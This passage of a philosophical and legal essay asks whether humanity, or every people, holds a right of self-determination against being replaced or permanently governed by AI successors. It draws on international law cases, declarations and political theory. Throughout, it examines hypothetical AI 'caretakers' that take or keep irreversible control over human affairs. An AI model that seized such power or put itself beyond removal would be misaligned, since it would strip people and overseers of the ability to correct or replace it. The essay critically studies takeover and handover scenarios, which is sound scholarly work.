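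The Court also held that in cases of foreign occupation, self-determination is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. The right therefore works partly as an immunity, since governments have no power to sign it away. An older study published by the United Nations had reported that this view was gaining ground but did not yet have majority support in the courts. Dehm's note on the opinion points out that the Court has still recognised only "aspects" of the right as peremptory. An agreement to hand a country over to AI would raise the question of whether the right is peremptory in a setting very different from foreign occupation.

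### A right that no individual can claim

In 1984 Chief Bernard Ominayak of the Lubicon Lake Band, an indigenous community in Alberta, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Canada had violated the band's right to self-determination by letting the province lease the band's land for oil and gas exploration. He used a procedure that allows individuals to bring complaints against a government. In *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), the Committee decided that no individual could claim to be a victim of a violation of self-determination, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives that right to peoples as such. It considered the case under the article that protects members of minorities in practising their culture, and found that Canada had violated that article.

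The Committee's decision treats self-determination as a right held only by the group, but a reductionist can answer that the procedure was open only to individuals, so the Committee decided only who may complain. The minority-rights article also covered much of the harm. If individual members can complain under it that drilling is destroying their way of life, the group's right may add little.

The 2024 opinion gives the defender better support. The Court described the injuries to individual Palestinians, then separately considered how those injuries frustrated the development of the Palestinian people as a whole. It treated the harm to the people as partly a result of the harm to its members, but did not treat the two as the same violation.

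It can also be hard to show who may bring a claim for a people. In *A. D. v. Canada* (1984), which came before the Lubicon decision, the UN Human Rights Committee dismissed a complaint made on behalf of the Mikmaq, another indigenous people in Canada, because the man who brought it had not shown that he had authority to act for them. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, few human rights treaties proclaim self-determination, and there is often dispute about who the "peoples" in them are. Someone who brought a complaint for humanity would face the same problem of proving authority, on a far larger scale.

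### How far the comparison with humanity goes

The Quebec judges mentioned a common language and culture among the things that help make a group a people, and humanity has neither. The Charter's wording is a further difficulty, because "equal rights" and "friendly relations among nations" presuppose several peoples who must live alongside each other. Even if AI successors counted as the missing outsider, their arrival would not make humanity one people, just as an army that invaded all of Europe would not make the French, the Poles and other Europeans one people.

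The duties of self-determination fall mainly on states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a nation's right is directed most obviously at other nations, but could also place duties on individuals. Existing law does not specify what an AI system owes to a people, and it binds an AI company chiefly through the government that regulates it. This is a serious gap in the law, but it need not limit a moral right. Whatever makes it wrong for an empire to rule a people without its consent seems to apply to a company too.

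The right to self-determination also binds a people's own government. The Quebec judges quote the jurist Antonio Cassese's reading of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement among European and North American states. On this reading, a central government may not bring about a "territorial or other change" against the will of the whole people. By that standard, a president who gave an AI permanent control of the country against the people's will would violate their right, even if no foreigner was involved. The law thus already binds some members of a people for the sake of the rest, as a joint right against replacement would have to bind the humans who build AI successors.

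Of the four elements the Court listed in 2024, the freedom to determine political status and development most resembles a claim to direct the future. An AI that used the Earth's minerals and energy for its own purposes might also violate a people's control of its resources. The protection against dispersal covers the killing case but probably not the childless case, because it applies to acts aimed at breaking up a population, and a people whose members freely have fewer children is not the target of such an act.

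The law of occupation is more relevant to a caretaker. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), a summary of the court's 2024 opinion, explains that an occupying power must administer the territory for the benefit of the local population. But occupation is in principle temporary and can never make the occupier sovereign, so governing well does not give an occupier the right to stay. If the same principle applied to AI, a system might be justified in taking control briefly to stop an engineered plague, but would have to return it afterwards.

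The Court also held that Israel still had obligations in Gaza after withdrawing its army in 2005, in proportion to its continued control over the borders and the movement of people and goods. It reasoned that these obligations depend on whether a state can exercise authority, even if it has no soldiers present. An AI that left elected governments in office but could overrule them at any time might likewise count as being in charge.

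The Court added that the Palestinian territory's dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired its people's self-determination. Countries that relied on one AI for food, electricity and medicine might be in a similar position even if the AI never threatened them. Dependence alone can't be enough to impair self-determination, though, since many self-governing countries import most of their food. The Court was describing a territory whose borders and land Israel also controlled.

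In finding that Quebec had internal self-determination, the Canadian judges relied on the fact that Quebecers help to govern Canada, and listed the offices they had held. Humans under an AI caretaker would have no equivalent, because no human could ever hold the highest position or help choose who did. Nations would keep their parliaments and schools, as Quebec does, and one could argue that this is internal self-determination, but they would be more like a province with wide local powers and no seats in the national parliament.

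#### Whether humans are prepared

The 1960 rule about preparedness applies most directly to the argument for a caretaker. Someone who favours handover may say that people are too short-sighted and quarrelsome to manage nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and superintelligence. Colonial officials similarly said that colonised peoples could not manage the strenuous conditions of their time. Some colonies did have very few graduates or trained administrators, but the General Assembly held that lack of preparation was no reason to delay independence.

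The colonial argument differs from the argument for AI rule in two important ways. First, the colonial argument was usually false as well as insulting. Colonial subjects were as capable of governing as their rulers, and where they lacked training, it was often because the rulers had not provided any. An AI might really be better at governing than any human, and the difference might never disappear. Second, the word "pretext" suggests a motive. Colonial powers profited from their colonies and judged for themselves when those colonies were ready, so a strict rule was a sensible precaution against self-serving excuses. An AI with no such interest would not have that motive.

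The second difference helps the caretaker's case less than it seems to, because people deciding whether to accept an AI's rule would have to rely on evidence about its motives that came largely from the AI or the company that built it. A rule that guards against self-serving judgements would apply to both. The first difference is more serious. If the 1960 rule rests only on the equal ability of all peoples, it does not extend to a ruler that is truly more able. It extends to such a ruler only if being governed well by others is no substitute for governing oneself. That is a question for moral philosophy, and the resolution's wording is compatible with either view.

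#### How to find out what a people wants

A handover to AI would be hard to reconcile with the rules on consent. An irreversible handover fits none of the three outcomes in Resolution 1541. It is not independence, it is not free association because people could not leave, and it is not integration unless humans joined a larger political community as the AI's equals. The 1970 category of "any other political status" might be broad enough to include it. But the Court has called self-determination inalienable, and a right that a people could exercise once and then lose forever is hard to call inalienable. Integration can also be permanent, but people who integrate normally keep a vote in the larger state.

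The Chagos case shows how a people's dependence on the other party can undermine its consent. If an AI already ran most of the economy, ministers who signed a handover of power to it might be no freer than the Mauritian ministers of 1965. Free, prior and informed consent would also require people to understand the change and decide before it was under way. Understanding it may be the hardest condition to meet, because voters can learn what joining Canada would mean but have no example of a society that has lived for a century under an AI it cannot remove.

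These are strict conditions, and outside the colonial setting the law may require much less. Klabbers (2019) argues that the Chagos opinion narrows self-determination to fit decolonisation, and that in other contexts it is mostly a right "to be heard and taken seriously" when one's fate is affected. An AI caretaker could respect this right by consulting people and giving reasons for its decisions. The Court's treatment of occupation in 2024 goes well beyond a right to a hearing, but it still concerns foreign rule over territory. *The Normative Status of Self-Determination in International Law* (2011) quotes the jurist John Dugard's complaint that supporters of the right make little attempt to define its content "with any precision". A defender of humanity's right can borrow principles from this law, but cannot assume that a court would apply them to AI.

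### One people or every people

The right of self-determination could apply to replacement in two ways. Humanity could count as a single people, or each existing people could hold its own right, in which case replacement would violate all of these rights at once. The two readings lead to different conclusions about the four cases.

| Case | Humanity is one people | Every people has its own right |
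|---|---|---|
| Killing case | Violates the right of one people | Violates the right of every people |
| Childless case | No violation, unless someone manipulates people out of having children | No violation, with the same exception |
| Caretaker case | A violation, even if every nation still runs its own affairs | A violation only for peoples who lose control of their own affairs |
| Referendum case | Depends on whether a majority can decide for humanity | A violation for every people that voted against |

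Existing law does not support treating all of humanity as a single people. Doing so would give humanity the right that the argument needs, but it could weaken the protection that smaller peoples already have. If humanity were the only people that counted, a worldwide majority could hand over Iceland, which has fewer than half a million people, to AI successors even if everyone who lived there objected.

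The Quebec reference suggests how to avoid this. It recognised two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, and neither can simply overrule the other, even though Quebec is part of Canada. Humanity might be a people in the same way that Canadians are, with other peoples inside it who keep their own rights. That would make it more acceptable to treat humanity as one people, but humanity would still lack the shared institutions that Canada has.

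The every-people reading gives a strong objection to an AI seizing power, and it requires few philosophical assumptions and no new right-holder. It also explains why one country may not decide the matter for the rest. Suppose American voters approved an AI that then took control of the world. They might have exercised their own self-determination, but they would have violated everyone else's, because Resolution 2625 gives all peoples the right to determine their status without outside interference. Every other state could object, including on behalf of peoples too weak to protest, because the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states.

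However, the every-people reading makes replacement a greater wrong to some peoples than to others, because some have no self-government to lose. If a dictator has ruled a minority harshly for decades, an AI caretaker that gave the minority its own schools, courts and local assembly would bring it closer to self-determination than it had ever been. On this reading, the AI's rule would be an improvement for that minority, even though the same AI's rule over Denmark would be wrong. That may be right about the minority's present situation, but it leaves out that the minority might one day have overthrown the dictator, and that it could never become fully self-governing under a caretaker.

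The reading also depends on humanity's division into peoples. If migration and marriage merged all peoples into one over several centuries, with a single language and culture, humanity would be a people by anyone's standard and would hold the right as a whole. It would be odd if human beings acquired a common right against AI rule only by losing their differences. A supporter of the reading can reply that the merged people would have a common life that humanity now lacks, but this does not explain why the merger should change the objection to a caretaker.

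Most importantly, the every-people reading barely covers decisions that belong to no people in particular. The subtler AI caretaker, for example, would leave every government its present powers and decide only larger matters, such as whether to settle other planets. No single people has the right to make those decisions for everyone. Each people would therefore keep what its own right covers, and no one's self-determination would seem to have suffered, yet human beings would no longer direct their shared future. A defender of the reading could answer that each people has a right to take part in any decision that greatly affects it. But that right presupposes that all the peoples are making the decision together, and the right to make it could not belong to any of them separately.

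## Humankind as a holder of rights in international law

Decisions that belong to no single people might belong to humankind, and some international lawyers think humankind already has legal rights. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian jurist who presided over the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and later sat on the International Court of Justice, makes the fullest case in *Humankind as a Subject of International Law*. He defines humankind as all members of the human species, including future generations. A subject of law is anyone who can hold legal rights and duties. States were once the only subjects of international law, but international organisations and individuals now have rights and duties under it too. Cançado Trindade argues that humankind is now also a subject, alongside states and these others.

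Treaties on the sea, outer space and the environment increasingly refer to mankind, and he thinks some of them give it rights. International courts have described humanity as a victim of the worst crimes. He adds that peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, exist to put the basic values of the whole international community above the interests of any one state. This last point is not enough to show that humankind has rights, because a rule can serve a group without giving it rights. For example, a law that requires headlights at night protects everyone on the road without making road users a legal person.

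Cançado Trindade concedes that humankind's capacity to act is "still in statu nascendi", or only just coming into being. He also writes that a subject of law generally has this capacity, so by his own account humankind is an incomplete subject. He responds by comparing humankind to children. In a 2002 opinion on the rights of the child, he argued that people remain legal persons even if they cannot exercise their rights themselves, and he thinks the same is true of humankind. Living people could represent it on behalf of present and future generations.

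Children, however, have parents or courts to act for them, whereas humankind has a legal representative only for the deep seabed. If a company announced that it was building AI successors, states could protest in their own names, but nobody would have the authority to object on behalf of humankind.

### The deep seabed and outer space

The strongest evidence for Cançado Trindade's view is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It covers the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, called the Area, which has large deposits of nickel, cobalt and manganese. Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in these resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, whose members are the states that have joined the Convention.

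These rules legally bar any state, company or individual from appropriating any part of the Area, and bar states from recognising anyone's claim to have done so. In Hohfeld's terms, mankind has a claim that others not appropriate the seabed, and also an immunity, since an attempt to take ownership has no legal effect. The parties also agreed never to amend the basic principle that the Area is the common heritage of mankind. Serracino Inglott reports the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy's view that these rules undoubtedly made humanity a subject of sovereign rights. In 2011 the judges who hear seabed disputes suggested that the Authority might be able to claim compensation for damage to the Area, because it acts on mankind's behalf.

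The right is less secure in practice. Most industrial countries joined the Law of the Sea Convention only after a 1994 agreement had changed the mining rules in their favour, and mankind had no way to accept or reject the change. The United States has never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining beyond national waters.

The main difficulty for the argument about AI, though, is what this right entitles mankind to. The Convention requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and that the Authority share the profits fairly. Mankind is entitled to the benefits, but the Authority makes the decisions. An AI caretaker could offer the same arrangement for the whole world. If it ran the seabed more fairly than governments do, it would serve mankind's interest in the minerals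 better than the present Authority. Human beings currently make the Authority's decisions because states negotiated a treaty that puts governments in control, but the Convention does not give mankind a right to a human representative.

Outer space law gives humankind less. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and calls astronauts envoys of mankind, but no authority acts for mankind there. The 1979 Moon Agreement extended the common heritage principle to the Moon and its resources, but it has fewer than twenty parties, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Serracino Inglott thinks consistency requires the common heritage principle to cover any resource that nobody could sensibly own, and notes that powerful states have been reluctant to accept this.

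### Humanity as the victim of a crime

In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men at a farm after the fall of Srebrenica. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, but said his unit would have killed him if he had refused. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to ten years in prison. According to the ICTY's *The International Criminal Tribunal Hands Down Its First Sentence* (1996), no international court had sentenced anyone for such a crime since the trials in Nuremberg and Tokyo.

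In *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), the judges wrote that when someone attacks an individual in a crime against humanity, "humanity comes under attack and is negated". They held that "the concept of humanity as victim" is the essential feature of these crimes. When they considered whether the threat to Erdemović's life could excuse him, they held that his life and a victim's life were not fully equivalent, because the crime was directed at humanity as well as at the victim. They also refused to derive his sentence from the usual penalties for murder, since a murder need not involve an assault on humanity.

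This is good evidence for the defender's claim that the killing case would wrong humanity as well as everyone who died. But the judgment did not last, because the appeal judges found in 1997 that Erdemović's guilty plea was not an informed one and sent the case to a new chamber, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead and received five years. In 2000, the appeal judges in the Duško Tadić case held that crimes against humanity are not inherently more serious than war crimes. That would be surprising if every crime against humanity also had humanity as a victim.

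Other judges have used similar language. Cançado Trindade cites the 1997 trial judgment against Tadić and the Rwanda tribunal's *Prosecutor v. Kambanda* (1998). Jean Kambanda was prime minister of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. According to Cançado Trindade, the judges counted humanity among the victims of genocide, along with the people who were killed.

These judges may not have been thinking of humankind as a group. "Humanity" can mean all human beings or the quality of being humane. Cançado Trindade separates the two meanings himself, and observes that the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals connect the word with respect for human dignity. On that reading, a massacre negates humanity much as a rigged trial negates justice, and a value like justice is not a victim with a complaint of its own. In support of the collective reading, he can cite the International Law Commission, a UN body of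 legal experts, which concluded in 1986 that "humanity" in this context meant the human kind as a whole, in both its individual and its collective forms. But the Commission also described a "natural link" between the individual and humankind, each being an expression of the other. A reductionist could accept that description, because it identifies no harm to humankind beyond the harm to individual people.

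Even on the most generous reading, the law on crimes against humanity covers replacement only if it happens by killing people. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and enslavement committed as part of an attack on civilians. An AI caretaker that keeps everyone safe commits none of these acts, and neither do people who choose not to have children.

### Texts about humanity's future

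Few official texts come as close to describing what is wrong with the caretaker as UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Article 2 calls for every effort to ensure that present and future generations have "full freedom of choice as to their political, economic and social systems". After an irreversible handover, later generations could not choose a system in which human beings had the final say, even if people alive at the time had approved the handover in a referendum and the AI then governed well.

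Under Article 3, the living "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity. That condition presumably rules out forcing anyone to have children, so in the childless case the article might justify generous support for parents but not much more. Article 6 adds that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species.

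However, UNESCO's member states adopted this text as a non-binding declaration, and most of its articles set out what people "should" do. It refers to the needs and interests of future generations and the responsibilities of the living. An interest theorist might infer a right of humankind from those interests if they are important enough, but the member states did not include one in the declaration.

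A French draft declaration from 2015 treats humanity as a holder of rights. Before the Paris climate conference, President François Hollande asked Corinne Lepage, a lawyer and former environment minister, to report on the rights of humanity. Her report, *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité* (Lepage 2015), contains the draft, which has four principles, six rights and six duties. Article 10 gives humanity a right "au libre choix de déterminer son destin" (to freely choose and determine its own destiny). The French text uses the word *droit* (right), though some English translations mention only a freedom of choice, which sounds more like a liberty.

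The commentary on the draft says that humanity may exercise this right only by democratic means and must take the long term into account. It adds that human rhythms should be respected, rather than those of technology and financial markets, and that people need the means to cope with an accelerating world. Lepage's team was thinking mainly of the environment, but the point would apply to a company that transferred power to AI faster than the public could discuss it. Article 4 would also prevent people alive today from excessively reducing later generations' choices.

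The draft's history suggests that governments would have risked little by accepting it. Article 3 guarantees the continuity of humanity's existence, yet Lepage records that her team and the foreign ministry of France, which has nuclear weapons, agreed that the principle did not affect the country's strategic interests at all. The word "disarmament" is missing from the final version. Lepage describes the draft's legal reach as modest, but adds that declarations can lead to binding law. The 1959 declaration on the rights of the child, for example, helped lead to the convention of 1989. Ten years after Lepage's report, the Association des Amis de la Déclaration des droits de l'Humanité's *La Déclaration Universelle des Droits de l'Humanité* (2025) lists cities, universities and other organisations among the draft's supporters, but still expresses only the hope that states will adopt it.

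A third text, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, would have had legal force if states had agreed to it. The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed it in their 2002 article *Protecting the Endangered Human*. The convention would have banned reproductive cloning and genetic changes that children inherit. The three scholars feared that such techniques could create a new species, that posthumans and ordinary humans would see each other as threats, and that one group might slaughter the other. They therefore described species-altering experiments as a new kind of crime against humanity, and said that no scientist, company or country had the authority to conduct them on everyone's behalf.

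The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that genetic enhancement would more likely produce a continuous range of people than two hostile species, and that people of very different abilities already live in the same societies without killing each other over those differences. In *Genetic Enhancement: A Threat to Human Rights?* (2008), Elizabeth Fenton raised the more basic objection, shared with the reductionist, that Annas appeals to human rights without showing that anyone's human rights would be violated.

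The proposed ban concerned embryos and reproductive cells, so it would not have covered AI. Bostrom's reply is also less reassuring about AI, since there would probably be no gradual range of beings between humans and AI systems. The proposal's claim about authority applies best to AI, and it does not depend on a prediction of slaughter. If no company may decide on everyone's behalf to alter the human species, it is hard to see how a company could have the authority to replace it.

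### The sceptical reading

Despite these texts, a sceptic can deny that humankind holds any rights in international law, except perhaps rights in the seabed. The table shows that the texts rarely combine a binding rule, a right for humankind and someone to enforce it.

| Source | Is it binding? | What it offers humankind | Who can act for humankind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | Yes, on states that have joined | Rights in seabed resources | The Seabed Authority |
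| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, on states that have joined | A shared interest in the use of space | Nobody |
| Law on crimes against humanity | Yes, and individuals can go to prison | The status of victim, in some judgments | Nobody, though courts can punish the offender |
| UNESCO's 1997 declaration | No | Responsibilities of the living towards later generations | Nobody |
| 2015 French draft | No | A right to determine its own destiny | Nobody |
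| 2002 treaty proposal | No, since states never adopted it | Protection against altering the species | Nobody |

The closer a text comes to giving humanity a right to direct the future, the less legal force it has. Lepage's inventory of binding treaties includes the "laws of humanity" in the rules of war, the interest of humanity in Antarctica, world heritage sites and the common concern of humanity about the climate. None of these gives humanity a say over its own future.

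The sceptic adds that "mankind" in such treaties may be a beneficiary without being a right-holder. In English law, if a woman leaves money in trust for her two nephews, they can sue a trustee who steals it. If she leaves it for the relief of poverty, the poor benefit, but in general no particular poor person can sue, and public officials are responsible for protecting the fund. Mankind's position under the Law of the Sea Convention resembles that of the poor. The comparison is inexact because the Convention expressly vests the rights in mankind, while a charitable trust does not vest its money in the poor. A sceptic has to treat the Convention's wording as a figure of speech, which is an awkward way to read a treaty's central article.

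The law could also protect the future without giving humankind any rights. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) state what existing law already requires, and hold that human rights law is not limited to people now alive. If that is correct, people born in 2300 will have the same rights to life and political participation as anyone else, and the living must not make those rights impossible to exercise. A lawyer could challenge an irreversible handover to AI on that basis without mentioning humankind. But those would be individual rights, so they would not help in the childless case, where no one is born to hold them.

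### AI and the law of humankind

This body of law developed before anyone had to consider AI successors, and lawyers have barely begun to apply it to them. The Association's conference at the UN in Geneva in May 2025 was a modest start, with an AI expert on a panel about human security, health, scientific progress and education.

Legal debate about advanced AI has paid more attention to whether AI systems should become legal persons. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, that none is required to, and that all should refrain for now. He worries that companies would use AI personhood to avoid responsibility. For instance, if a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, its manufacturer could direct injured people to claim damages from the car, which would own nothing.

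Chesterman also asks whether, if AI became superintelligent, humanity would still "control the pen" that decides who counts as a person. The question may eventually be whether AI systems recognise human beings as persons. He suggests that legal personality could then depend on humanity's ability to preserve its own "moral and institutional sovereignty". A right against replacement would protect something close to this sovereignty, though Chesterman treats it as something people need to hold on to and does not argue that anyone owes it to them. A purely legal right would also be vulnerable in this scenario, because an AI system that took control of the courts and legislatures could repeal it, leaving humanity with only a moral right to appeal to.

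### From a legal right to a moral one

Even if every state signed a treaty giving humankind the right to direct its own future, this would not prove that humanity had the right all along. Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. The inherent reason is that it matters for its own sake, as a child does. The instrumental reason is that treating it as a person is useful, as it is with a company. Indian law recognises some temples as persons, and New Zealand law recognises a river, without anyone having to prove that a temple or a river can fare well or badly.

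Mankind's rights in the seabed look instrumental. The states that wrote the treaty gave the minerals to mankind to stop the few countries with deep-sea technology from taking them all, and did not first have to decide whether humankind was a moral right-holder. A treaty on AI successors could be similarly practical, for example by giving governments a shared basis for stopping a reckless company.

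The absence of a legal right also doesn't prove the absence of a moral one. In *The Rights of (Future) Humans Qua Humans*, Woods (2016) points out that declarations of rights are "created rather than discovered" and shaped by the people who write them. The French and American declarations of the eighteenth century did not treat women or enslaved Africans as equal holders of rights. Few people now think that an enslaved man in 1790 had no moral right to freedom because he had no legal right to it. Woods argues that future people are in a similar position, and that human rights will not properly reflect their interests until the living accept them as members of the same community.

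The seabed rules show that a right of all humankind can have definite content, impose duties on identifiable parties and work through a representative, all without a world government. They therefore answer critics who suspect that such a right makes no sense because there is no world government to hold or enforce it. This removes one objection to the philosophical argument's second premise, which is that humanity is the kind of group that can hold a right. It leaves open whether humankind has an interest in governing itself that is weighty enough to bind others.

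A treaty could also create new moral duties, since states have a moral reason to keep their promises. If every country promised never to hand the future over to AI and one did it anyway, it would wrong the countries that had relied on its word. But their complaint would be about the broken promise, and they would have the same kind of complaint if it had broken a treaty on fishing quotas.

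## Why self-rule could matter even if others would rule better

The third premise of the argument is that humanity's interest in directing its own future is weighty enough to impose duties on others, and citing a treaty can't establish that. The caretaker case is the hardest test of this premise, especially if the AI would govern better than any human government. If people would still have a complaint under such an AI, it must be about who rules them.

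Rulers who produce better outcomes may not be better in every way that matters. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares two uses of AI. Accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, so a patient has little reason to care whether a doctor or a machine reads the scan. But he thinks something would be lost if a machine sentenced criminals, even if it were less biased than a judge, because it does not share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decisions as a judge can.

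Tasioulas also argues that some choices have no best answer. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the best profession for her. Many of a civilisation's choices may be like this. If settling Mars and leaving it alone are both reasonable, greater intelligence gives an AI no special claim to decide between them. Tasioulas sees value in people making such choices for themselves. This leaves fewer things that a caretaker could do better than people, but it could still be better at curing diseases and preventing wars.

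### Self-rule as a means to something else

In a well-known 1990 article, Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defend national self-determination. They start from groups whose shared culture shapes much of their members' lives, which they call encompassing groups. People usually belong to such a group because they grew up in it, and how they see themselves depends partly on belonging. Their lives therefore tend to go worse when the group declines, and their self-respect suffers when others despise it. Margalit and Raz value self-government mainly because it tends to protect the group and its standing.

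The cultural part of this defence would fail if AI were shown to govern better. If an AI kept the Welsh language alive more effectively than any Welsh parliament could, that reason for having a Welsh parliament would disappear. The part about self-respect is harder to dismiss, because a man whose court-appointed guardian manages his finances perfectly may still feel humiliated. People can get used to being outclassed, as they have in chess, which they still play and take pride in playing well even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess players still choose their own moves, whereas people under an AI caretaker would not choose the course of their civilisation.

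Margalit and Raz add that the right entitles a group to decide whether to govern itself, and that the group may decide badly. Proof that AI governs better would then give people a reason to choose AI rule, but would not entitle anyone else to choose it for them. Humanity probably cannot claim such a right, because an encompassing group needs a common culture, though not a government, and humanity has only fragments of a common culture.

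Allen Buchanan's theory makes the right depend even more on how the ruler behaves. He argues that a group may leave a state without the state's agreement only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as large-scale human rights violations. It seems to follow that the subjects of a just caretaker would have no injustice to remedy.

But Buchanan also holds that where democracy is feasible, a government needs democratic authorisation to be legitimate, because otherwise its power is hard to reconcile with the equality of the people it rules. Permanent AI rule over people who could govern themselves democratically might then be an injustice in itself. And if a permanent AI caretaker governed justly for two hundred years and then began to mistreat people, they would have every right to remove it but no way to do so. Even someone who accepts a right to self-rule only as a remedy for injustice therefore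 has a reason to oppose an irreversible handover to a ruler with a perfect record.

### Being good enough

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman argue in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009) that a state has a right to govern itself if it adequately protects its own people's human rights and respects everyone else's. On their view, outsiders who took over such a state would disrespect its members, even if they governed it better.

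Ordinary morality treats individuals in a similar way. A court will appoint a guardian for a man's money only if he is unable to manage it himself, not merely because his sister would manage it better. Parents may keep their children even if the couple next door are wiser and more patient. If the same standard applies to groups, a people that governs itself adequately has no duty to hand power to a better ruler. Altman and Wellman require more of a people than Resolution 1514 did, which rejected inadequate preparation as a pretext for delaying independence.

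A supporter of handover can reply that what counts as adequate depends on the task. Someone who drives a van well may be unfit to fly an airliner, and people who managed a world of farms and factories may be unable to manage one in which a small laboratory can engineer a plague. This argument is serious but limited. It might justify putting an AI in charge of detecting plagues, but it gives no reason to let the AI decide what new kinds of mind should exist or how far civilisation should spread.

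The larger difficulty is that Altman and Wellman's right belongs to groups that perform the functions of a state. Norway performs them, but no institutions do so for humanity as a whole, and many existing governments do so badly. Their theory therefore protects well-governed peoples individually. Like the every-people reading of international law, it offers little guidance on decisions that belong to no particular people.

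### Seeing institutions as one's own

Anna Stilz bases self-determination on individuals' interest in being able to see the institutions that rule them as their own. She argues that if the Allies occupying Germany after 1945 had annexed it and governed it justly, instead of restoring self-government, Germans would still have had a complaint, because a foreign power would have imposed their institutions on them.

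Her account captures what many people would dislike about the caretaker. They could agree with every law it made and still feel like guests in a well-run hotel. But this feeling might not last. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Children who had never known another ruler might think of the caretaker as theirs, just as Danes think of their constitution as theirs.

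A defender of self-rule can answer that people's approval of a ruler counts for little if their disapproval would have made no difference. Danes can amend their constitution, which is partly why it is theirs. On this view, the caretaker's subjects could really regard its rule as their own only if they could end it.

Stilz's account also works better for nations than for humanity. Germans had a political life of their own to resume, whereas people regard few worldwide institutions as theirs.

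### The kind master

Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free, because everything he does depends on the master's continued permission. Pettit calls this domination. Someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere in your choices and you do not control that power, even if they never use it.

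*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador with a good owner has a very pleasant life, but it cannot change owners and has no say in whether it breeds.

Iris Marion Young argued that a people is self-determining when others cannot dominate it. She rejected the view that a people is self-determining as long as outsiders leave it alone, because peoples live close together and constantly affect each other. She thought they therefore need shared institutions to negotiate and settle their disputes.

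Proof that AI governs better makes no difference to this argument, because the master in Pettit's example is already as kind as anyone could wish. A group can also have a master without having a government, so the argument can apply to humanity as it is now. For these reasons, domination is the most promising ground for humanity's right. Young's point about institutions still matters, though, because people who removed an AI caretaker with nothing to put in its place might soon be ruled by a dozen executives or generals.

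Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of the republican view, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. A human master may be kind today and cruel tomorrow, but engineers might build an AI that would never turn cruel. Its subjects would then have nothing to fear, and on this view they would be as free as people without a master. A republican can reply that slaves lack more than security. They cannot insist on anything, so even good treatment is a gift from the master. And if the AI could never change, people would live indefinitely under values its makers chose and nobody could amend.

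One objection is that good parents also have great power over their children without wronging them, so if human beings are to a superintelligence as toddlers are to adults, perhaps the caretaker does not wrong them either. But a toddler cannot yet run any kind of life, and her parents are supposed to prepare her to run her own, whereas human adults can already run theirs. Some adults, including some people with severe dementia, do need a guardian for the rest of their lives, but a court can still review the arrangement and replace the guardian. The caretaker's power over human beings would be permanent, and nobody else could review it or replace the caretaker.

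| Ground of self-determination | Does proof that AI governs better defeat it? | Does it require institutions that humanity lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Members' well-being and self-respect (Margalit and Raz) | Mostly, though the group may still decide whether to govern itself | No, but it requires a common culture |
| Remedy for injustice (Buchanan) | Yes, unless the lack of democracy is itself an injustice | No |
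| Respect for a group's ability to govern itself (Altman and Wellman) | No, as long as the group governs adequately | Yes |
| Seeing institutions as one's own (Stilz) | No, but people might come to see the AI's rule as their own | Yes |
| Freedom from domination (Young and Pettit) | No | Not to have the complaint, but probably to prevent domination |

### The dispute over handover

In the public dispute of autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay defending handover against its critics. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the five versions the essay describes, including "President Claude", named after the AI company Anthropic's model, and "Parliament of Angels". Teslo understands Alexander to favour the version called "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (roughly, that it had the values they intended), Alexander would rather let it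 choose a direction for itself and for humanity. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

This proposal is attractive because, if the AI shares people's values and understands the world far better than they do, any limit they put on it seems likely to make things worse by their own standards. But people also value self-government. A fully aligned AI would presumably account for this and might respond to Alexander's request by handing power back. People would then govern themselves because the AI had decided that they should, and if it could reverse that decision whenever it liked, they would still be under the power of a kind master.

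Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks where most people's consent comes in, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover. Alexander's condition that "we" must be satisfied makes the question of consent more pressing, because the people who test an AI are mostly employees of the company that built it. Teslo treats *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of handover. But a detailed plan doesn't answer her objection unless it also explains how the rest of the world could accept or refuse it.

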